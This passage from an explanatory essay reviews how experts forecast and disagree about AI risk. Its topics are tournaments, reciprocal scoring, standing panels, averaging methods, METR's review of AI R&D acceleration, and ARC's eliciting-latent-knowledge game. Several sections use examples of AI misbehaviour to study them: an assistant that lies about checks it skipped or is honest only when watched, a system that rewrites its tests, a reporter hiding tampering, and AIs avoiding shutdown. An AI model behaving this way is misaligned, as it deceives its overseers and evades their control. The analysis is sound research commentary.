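The rest of the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the experts are also better at forecasting extinction. All four results largely reflect the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are closer to one test than to four. The superforecasters came closer on clean energy. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically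 significant.

The institute also compared people's accuracy on near-term questions with their views about the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so a government can't simply pick the best near-term forecasters and adopt their estimate of extinction risk.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change algorithm did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. The same algorithm would predict human survival every year, and would be correct every year until humanity went extinct.

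The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to combine forecasts on ordinary questions. On extinction, though, the combined figure would depend heavily on how many superforecasters and how many experts the organisers happened to recruit.

### Paying people to predict each other

For questions with deadlines after 2030, XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another skilled group's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two groups that don't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Prizes are larger for predictions with a smaller squared distance from that median.

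Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that people who can't communicate need some way to coordinate on an answer, and the truth is a natural meeting point. If each person expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best choice is the most accurate estimate available.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also agree on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, copy a figure of 100 million from a quick search, or say zero without doing any work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it reaches the same figure, their only chance of winning is to do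 it too.

In a more general model, each forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize. Her best forecast is then a weighted average of her own estimate and the forecast she expects from the others. If she thinks their evidence is as unbiased as hers, these two numbers are the same and she reports her own estimate. But suppose she believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to say 2%, and gives the prize four times as much weight as the truth. Her best forecast is then (20 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 5.6%.

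Karger and colleagues ran an experiment in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers promised $100 each to the five people with the best Brier scores in one group, and to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters in another. A third group knew that its winners would be chosen at random.

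On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. On a second measure, which accounted for people's stated uncertainty, Brier scoring did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51). So predicting the experts worked nearly as well as predicting the outcome, and both worked better than no incentive.

These conditions were favourable because anyone can look up the oil price, and a sensible person expects a panel of superforecasters to be roughly right about next month's. Predicting the panel's forecast is therefore almost the same as predicting the price. With AI risk, many participants think the other side is biased, so under the model they no longer have a reason to report their own estimate.

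Karger and colleagues' answer to this problem is to recruit forecasters whose records are so good that nobody has reason to expect bias. XPT's results show how this can go wrong. If the organisers had used reciprocal scoring for the Mathematical Olympiad question, a participant who believed in 2022 that a gold medal by July 2025 was 60% likely should have answered 2.3% to win the prize for predicting the superforecasters. That answer would have earned a Brier score of 0.95 once the result was known, whereas her real belief would have earned 0.16.

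Confidential knowledge causes a similar difficulty. A forecaster who has found an obscure but important article should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. This works only for information that others can find. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model fail a safety test knows something that 50 outsiders can't discover, and would lose money by using it.

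They also discuss laziness and collusion between friends on different teams. They suggest judging people's written reasoning to address laziness, and better anonymity should make collusion harder.

XPT avoided one of these problems by asking participants for their own forecast and, separately, for a prediction of what experts and superforecasters would forecast. Participants could therefore state an unpopular view without lowering their reciprocal score. But the reward applied to the predictions about other people, so it could encourage participants to think harder about a question but did not directly pay them for an accurate forecast of their own.

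Participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores, the median chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. If skill at predicting others' forecasts indicates good judgement about the distant future, the true risk is probably closer to these figures than to the 3% given by experts overall.

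Hadshar points out another explanation. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may already know each other's views. The 0.24% also comes from only five experts.

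### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

XPT was a single event that ended before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks largely the same people new questions every month and is due to continue through 2028. When the institute introduced the panel publicly in November 2025, it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

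The institute chose the experts for their standing, so the panel has the weaknesses of any hand-picked group, but it includes more people from leading companies than the MIT Delphi panel did. In the first three waves, different kinds of experts gave similar forecasts, even though individuals disagreed widely. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a different mix of economists and computer scientists wouldn't have changed the medians much.

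Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters.

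The experts and superforecasters then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Reporting this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century that AGI has arrived. If one treats the experts' medians as a single person's forecast, the chance of agreement by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The 2050 date doesn't contradict ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI, because the systems differ and a majority of the panel might take some years to recognise AGI after it arrived.

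The same wave included a question about the length of software tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates this length, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the wave opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had made more than four-fifths of the expected rise less than three weeks after the wave opened.

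### What repetition adds

ESPAI's editions are hard to compare because different people reply each time. A standing panel can avoid this problem because researchers can compare each person's new answers with their earlier ones.

LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 people answered the question twice. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who replied can't explain the rise.

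The averages also hide changes in individual forecasts. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The same averages from two separate surveys would not have been enough to tell this pattern apart from a small shift by everyone.

Surveying the same panel repeatedly has its own problems. The panel had about 400 experts and superforecasters when it was introduced, so perhaps a third of them are missing from the comparison, and their views may have changed differently. The institute also publishes its results, so members can read what the others think before they answer again, as in a very slow Delphi study. If their answers move towards the group's, the cause could be learning or conformity.

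If the panel runs as planned, its greatest advantage will be a record of how accurately several hundred experts forecast questions about AI. XPT's results suggest that this record is unlikely to identify who is right about extinction, but it could show whose forecasts to trust on questions such as how soon models will be able to work unsupervised for a week.

### The dispute over the 23%

LEAP's AGI question uses intersubjective resolution, which means that a named panel's later opinion settles the question when no observable fact does. The organisers therefore don't need a definition that clearly includes or excludes every possible future system. But the forecast is then about people's opinions. This is easy to forget when reporting the result, and the institute forgot it in its first report on the panel.

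An early wave described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The moderate one lies between them. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality in December 2030. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid and 28% would choose slow. The institute reported the 23% as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress.

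A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Here are three forecasters who would all answer 23%:

| What the forecaster expects in December 2030 | Average share for rapid | Chance that rapid gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 23% for rapid, with most of the panel choosing moderate | 23% | 0% |
| A 25% chance that 80% choose rapid, otherwise 4% do | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23% | 25% |
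| A 50% chance that 42% choose rapid and narrowly make it the most popular, otherwise 4% do | 0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 4% = 23% | 50% |

The institute's reading would be correct if the panel were certain to vote unanimously in 2030, because the expected share of votes for "rapid" would then equal the chance that everyone chose it. A panel that disagrees this much is very unlikely to vote unanimously.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the problem in November 2025. He compared it to predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, which doesn't establish whether his chance of winning is, say, 70% or 90%. He also objected that panellists would be choosing the closest of three descriptions. Someone who thought AI had fallen short of even the slow scenario would still have to choose it, and someone could choose the rapid scenario without believing that everything in its description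 had come true.

One defender of the survey thought the original summary was only slightly inaccurate and the answers still showed that most experts took substantial progress seriously. This seems fair, since an expert who predicts that nearly a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario presumably doesn't think rapid progress is absurd. But nobody can turn the answers into a probability without knowing how each person expected the votes to vary.

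The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report and public summaries to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

The correction fixed the report, but the underlying data may still be flawed. An employee of the institute who took part as a forecaster admitted that he had misunderstood the question as asking how likely each scenario was to get the most votes. If other panellists did the same, the 23% is an average of answers to two different questions. Even panellists who understood the question could have held the same beliefs but given different answers. The second forecaster in the table, for example, would say 23% if she gave her mean estimate of the share, but 4% if she gave the share she thought most likely.

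The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this mistake, because respondents give the probability that more than half the panel will agree. An answer of 80% is therefore a real probability, though of agreement rather than of AGI. The panel could declare AGI too early, or refuse to recognise it for years. It is also unclear who would judge, since the institute has planned the panel only through 2028 and the question covers the rest of the century. A forecasting question about whether experts will consider alignment solved also has to specify who will judge.

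## Averages, opposing groups and the sources of disagreement

Surveys, Delphi panels and tournaments all collect individual answers, but most readers see a single number. The choice of average hardly matters when experts roughly agree, but they disagree so widely about the risk from AI that two correct averages of the same answers could differ by a factor of thirty.

### Three ways to average probabilities

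Suppose *n* experts give the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*. The mean is their sum divided by *n*:

Mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*) / *n*

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if the number of answers is even.

The geometric mean of odds takes more work. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The organisers convert each answer to odds, multiply all the odds together, take the *n*th root and convert the result back to a probability:

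*oᵢ* = *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *oₙ*)^(1/*n*)

Combined probability = *O* / (1 + *O*)

Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Fifty say 0.5% and fifty say 30%, so the mean is about 15%. These estimates are odds of 0.00503 and 0.429. Because the groups are the same size, the geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product, 0.0464, or a probability of about 4.4%. The table shows what happens when one or two people switch groups.

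| Experts at 0.5% and at 30% | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 15.0% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 50 and 50 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 4.4% |
| 49 and 51 | 15.5% | 30% | 4.6% |

Two people can therefore move the median from 0.5% to 30%. The median alone would suggest a sixtyfold rise in the danger, although 98 of the 100 experts hadn't changed their minds. The other two measures hardly move, but nobody on the panel believes the risk is 15% or 4.4%. The sceptics would consider 15% far too high, and the worried experts would consider 4.4% far too low.

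The geometric mean of odds is also more sensitive than the mean to very small estimates. If all fifty sceptics lower their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.5% to 0.005%, a hundredfold drop, the mean falls only from 15.3% to 15.0%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 4.4% to about 0.5%. But it can be too sensitive, because a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, whatever the other 99 people think. Analysts can replace zeros with some small number, but the result then depends on the number they pick.

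One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the organisers combine the experts' answers before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Everyone should then multiply their odds by three, and the geometric mean of odds rises from 4.4% to 12.2% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Updating the combined 15.3% gives 35%, but if each expert updates first, the mean of their new answers is 29%.

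The mean gives the right answer if its weights are updated after the test result. Suppose a government thinks that one side has the right picture of AI but can't tell which. Its estimate should be the mean, ½ × 0.5% + ½ × 30%. The test result should then make it trust the worried experts more, because they thought such a result more likely. Its trust in them rises from 50% to about 61%, which makes the weighted mean 35%. The 29% is too low because it still gives both sides equal weight.

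The geometric mean of odds seems better when forecasters roughly agree on how the world works and differ mostly through noise, as with forecasts of next month's oil price. Disagreement about extinction looks more like a split between two incompatible views, so the arithmetic mean is probably the better guide to how much precaution to take.

Either way, organisers should publish the distribution beside the average, ideally as a chart of every answer. Quartiles alone aren't enough. In a panel where 26 people say 0.5%, 48 say 15% and 26 say 30%, the quartiles are 0.5% and 30% and the mean is about 15%, just as in the evenly split panel, but nearly half the members believe the average figure. Organisers should also state their formula and how they handled zeros, and give separate figures for groups such as superforecasters and AI experts. The mean for ESPAI's general question on extinction was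 more than three times the median in 2023, so an accurate headline could have been reassuring or alarming depending on which figure it used.

### Are there really two groups?

Real panels don't split as cleanly as the invented one. In ESPAI's 2024 edition, for example, about half the respondents were between the two extremes. Experts might still form opposing groups based on their beliefs about AI rather than the probabilities they give.

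Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such groups among 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) They rated nine statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". Field describes two world views, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent", and these five statements are the main evidence for them:

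| Statement | World view | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
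| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who held one of the "tool" beliefs tended to hold the others, and to want AGI sooner. But Field inferred the two world views from correlations between pairs of answers, counting any that were statistically significant and at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The same correlations could appear if experts were spread along a scale from "tool" to "agent", with most near the middle. The two world views also seem to overlap a lot. Since 43% thought the risks overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both, although these beliefs belong to opposite world views.

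Field also tested how well respondents knew some AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. The share who had at most heard of the term was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem.

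Respondents who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. That may be true of some people, but, as with ESPAI's respondents, others may have learned the terms because they were already concerned. The group is also small. About 23% of respondents, or 20 to 25 people, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% is three or four people. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, since half the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

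An experiment within the survey gives a little evidence against Field's explanation. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided the subject of existential risk. None had a clear effect on opinions. If sceptics hadn't met the arguments before, one might expect Russell's to change their minds. But the passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each passage had about 22 readers, too few to detect a modest change.

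The sample has other weaknesses. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Most of them had published at NeurIPS, but most of the safety researchers who replied came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. Field puts safety researchers at 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten people. But each of their nine average ratings matches a whole number divided by seven (1.86 is 13/7 and 4.29 is 30/7), so these averages probably come from only seven people. The survey is useful for its list of beliefs that tend to go together, but it can't establish how many experts hold each world view.

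### Opponents look for their cruxes

A survey like Field's records what experts believe, but not what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in a later adversarial collaboration with 22 participants, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Half the participants were AI specialists who were concerned about AI, and the other half were sceptics, mainly superforecasters.

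The participants debated AI risk and searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. The researchers wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that people could learn from them long before 2100. For each candidate, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" answer and the probability they would then give to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

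The concerned group's median for that catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two sides stayed almost as far apart as before, even with a single topic and a group that had agreed to look for common ground.

One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty.

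A made-up example shows why a good crux can do little to narrow a disagreement. Anna puts the risk at 20% and gives the crux a 50% chance of coming true. She would move to 25% if it did and 15% if it didn't. Ben puts the risk at 0.12% and gives the crux a 20% chance. He would move to 0.4% if it came true and 0.05% if it didn't. If the crux comes true, both estimates rise and the gap between them widens from about 20 percentage points to about 25. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 15.

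Anna's two possible answers average out to her present 20%, and Ben's to his 0.12%, as they must if their beliefs are consistent. So neither expects the crux to change their own mind in any particular direction. It brings them closer on average only because they disagree about how likely the crux is. If its real chance is 35%, halfway between their estimates of it, the expected gap is about 18 points.

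The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Their medians were 40% and 30% for the chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question covered more outcomes than the one about 2100, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the answers suggest that many sceptics think AI could eventually be very dangerous and disagree mainly about how soon. The study had 11 people on each side, picked because they disagreed, so it can't show what divides experts in general. It also can't separate the effect of being a superforecaster from that of being a sceptic.

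### What experts disagree about

The MIT Delphi study distinguished disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. In AI safety, it helps to distinguish two more kinds of disagreement, those about concepts and those about the burden of proof.

Disagreements about facts are the ones that more evidence can settle. Two researchers might disagree about whether an AI monitor will notice when another model hides a fault in a program. They can test this by planting 1,000 faults and counting how many the monitor catches. Whether the same monitor would work on a superintelligent system is also a question of fact, but the decisive evidence might arrive too late to be useful, so experts may keep disagreeing about it for years.

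Other disagreements remain even when both people have the same evidence and expect the same results. Suppose a coding system rewrites its tests to get full marks. One researcher says it has a goal of its own, while another says it is a tool that did what training rewarded. If they predict the same behaviour from the next version, they disagree only about the concept of a goal. Field's statement that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" can produce this kind of disagreement. Survey designers can reduce it by describing behaviour instead, for example by asking whether a system will resist shutdown in more than 1% of tests.

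When people disagree about values, evidence can change what they think is at stake but not how much they care about it. Two advisers may agree that releasing a new model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and would probably bring a cancer treatment forward by five years. One would release it to help today's patients, and the other would refuse to risk everyone else's lives.

Disagreement about the burden of proof arises when the evidence is inconclusive and someone has to act anyway. One person thinks a developer must show that a system is safe, another that critics must show it is dangerous. Part of this comes from different views of the costs. If a needless pause costs *c* and a missed danger costs *d*, and the probability of danger is *p*, the expected cost of pausing is (1 − *p*)*c* and that of carrying on is *pd*. Pausing is better when

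*p* > *c* / (*c* + *d*)

Someone who thinks missing a danger is 99 times as bad as pausing needlessly should pause at any risk above 1%, while someone who thinks it is three times as bad should pause only above 25%. If both put the risk at 10%, they will give opposite advice despite agreeing on the facts.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That finding would be enough under a rule that a company must act once a crossing is plausible, but not under a rule that someone must first demonstrate the crossing.

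One dispute can combine several of these sources of disagreement. The forecasters at 0.12% and 20% were answering a factual question, but a sceptic may reason that no technology has ever ended humanity and demand very strong evidence before giving a probability far above zero. A concerned expert may think that building something more capable than people is dangerous unless someone can explain why it isn't. The two will then react differently to the same weak evidence.

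### When only some experts have seen the evidence

Two careful people can also disagree about a fact because only one of them has the data. A good example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up AI research and development (R&D) at the company. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it. The extracts quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, list what they could use, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and about 15 interviews with key staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

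METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put that share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

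Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk. This is a serious argument, and it means that disclosing information about danger can add to the danger, but it also suits the company.

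Private data can change even a simple estimate. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9 from Anthropic's index of test scores, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

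Outsiders drew different conclusions from what was left. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". It also describes OpenAI research, with richer published data, that found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a similar measure. thezvi found METR's result unsurprising and wants Congress to subpoena the rest. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies are progressing at different rates or whether the missing evidence explains the difference.

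Full access to the evidence wouldn't end the disagreement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

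Suppose 100 experts read METR's summary and 80 of them then say that AI is greatly accelerating research at Anthropic. If all 80 relied on METR, their judgements are not independent, because most of the evidence passed through the same four people, and an error by those four would mislead everyone. Survey organisers could ask respondents whether they have seen non-public data on a question and report separately the answers of those who have. They could also ask for an estimate that sets METR's report aside.

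It then matters how independent the people with access are. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on their cooperation, and Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since changed its policy to require a researcher in that position to withdraw. Under a separate arrangement described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories such as customer data and some details of model design. These terms should make it easier to publish evidence than those of the November report, although outsiders still won't be able to check everything.

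### Disagreement in an agreed text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), handles disagreement by drafting a text instead of averaging answers. Yoshua Bengio, the Chair, leads the writing team of more than 30 people with two lead writers and the chapter heads. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, reviewers from civil society and industry (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI), and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

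The writers and the Chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate", so they make the final decisions and no government or company has a veto. The writing team jointly has "full discretion" over the content, while the Chair, Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility" for the report. Bengio and colleagues don't say what happens if he and the team disagree, but "ultimate responsibility" suggests that he would decide.

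In their account of the process, they mention no vote, consensus threshold or minority statements. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. The contributors hold very different views. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, have both argued that AI is better understood as a normal technology than as a future superintelligence.

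Such differences can appear in the text as a range of possibilities. For example, Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 slows down or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. Hinton and Narayanan could both accept that sentence. A reader learns that the question is open, but not how many contributors favour each outcome or why.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait may leave society exposed. The report doesn't choose between acting and waiting, so people who disagree about values or the burden of proof can still accept its summary of the evidence.

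This makes the report useful for looking up what researchers have found, but a poor measure of how far they agree. To measure agreement better without changing the drafting process, the organisers could privately ask each writer and adviser whether they accept the wording of the most disputed sentences, then print the count and the main objection to each in a note. If 28 of 30 writers accepted the sentence about 2030 but only 16 accepted one about losing control of AI, a minister would know which to rely on.

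## What it can mean to solve a safety problem

Suppose a company tests its coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and finds that in 60 of them it lies to the user, saying it ran a check that it skipped. Engineers retrain the assistant on examples of honest reports. It doesn't lie in any of 1,000 new tasks, and the company announces that it has solved deception.

Experts could accept all these numbers and still disagree about the announcement, because it leaves five things open:

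| What the claim leaves open | The fix is a solution if | It isn't, or nobody knows, if |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem | "Deception" means false reports about skipped checks | It means any attempt to mislead, including by leaving things out |
| Which systems, and how capable | The claim covers this assistant | It covers later models whose work nobody can check |
| Standard of assurance | Lying in fewer than 1 task in 100 is good enough | The limit is 1 task in a million |
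| Cost in performance | Users accept an assistant that works 20% more slowly | They switch to a faster rival that lies |
| In whose hands | Only the company can retrain the assistant | Anyone can download it and train the honesty out again |

Researchers call the extra time and money that safety requires the "alignment tax". If the tax is high, a fix that works perfectly in the laboratory can still fail in practice, because a company under pressure from rivals may not use it.

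Whether a safety problem is solved can depend on who controls the system, because a method that works for one developer does nothing about another who doesn't use it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's four-year project to align superintelligence and now works on alignment at Anthropic, is pleased that simple training makes models behave well. But he admits in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that similar training could fairly easily produce a malicious version of Anthropic's model Claude that is just as capable as the real one.

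The standard of assurance takes the most explaining, because researchers have proposed several that are hard to compare.

### No known counterexample

One of the strictest standards for a solution comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a training method for which they can't think of a counterexample, even after trying hard. The method has to work however capable the model becomes and whatever it learns.

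ARC imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and picks one whose footage looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the footage still looks fine. The system must in some sense know about the swap, since it needed that information to predict the footage. ARC wants to train an extra part of the model, the "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from what the system knows.

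The research proceeds as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method produces a dishonest reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible, but otherwise has to propose something new. The early rounds go roughly like this:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on simple cases where people know what happened, and hope it stays honest in hard ones. | The reporter learns to say what a person watching the footage would believe. This gives the right answer in every simple case and the wrong one when people can't see the tampering. |
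| Let a person run the vault, try to fool colleagues, and then label what really happened. | The reporter learns to reason as well as possible with human concepts. It spots the tricks a person could invent but misses an attack based on physics that people don't understand. |
| Use AI assistants to teach people the missing science. | Putting the knowledge into a form people understand may take far more computing power than training the vault system did, which makes the method too expensive. |
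| Have people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts the footage best. | That picture may not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, so people can't use it to answer the question. |

If the breaker describes a way a model could work, the method has to cope with it, even if it is unlikely. But Christiano and colleagues count a failure against the method only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Borderline cases, where people can't say what the right answer is, don't count.

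They have two reasons for being this strict. A method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They also think the worst case could be easier to study, because researchers can work through simple imagined cases without waiting for experiments.

The company's fix for its coding assistant fails this test. The breaker can simply suggest that the assistant has learned to be honest only when it expects someone to check, since that would produce the same record over the 1,000 tasks.

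ARC's standard sets three of the five parameters very strictly. It covers systems of any capability, requires success in the worst case, and allows only a small amount of extra computing. But "no known counterexample" is not a proof, and how convincing it is depends on how thoroughly people have searched for one. People trust a cipher that specialists have attacked for decades more than one that nobody has tried to break, even if both are unbroken.

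ARC widened the search by offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required an entry to handle all the counterexamples described so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. An entry could therefore win even if ARC soon thought of a new counterexample. One idea was to have people run experiments that would expose any tampering. ARC replied in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* that the sensors recording the experiment might have been tampered with too.

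Even complete success at the game would yield only a method that appears to work on paper and is ready for practical tests. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 survey, experts still rated eliciting latent knowledge as highly important but not tractable for $10 million.

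### A mathematical guarantee

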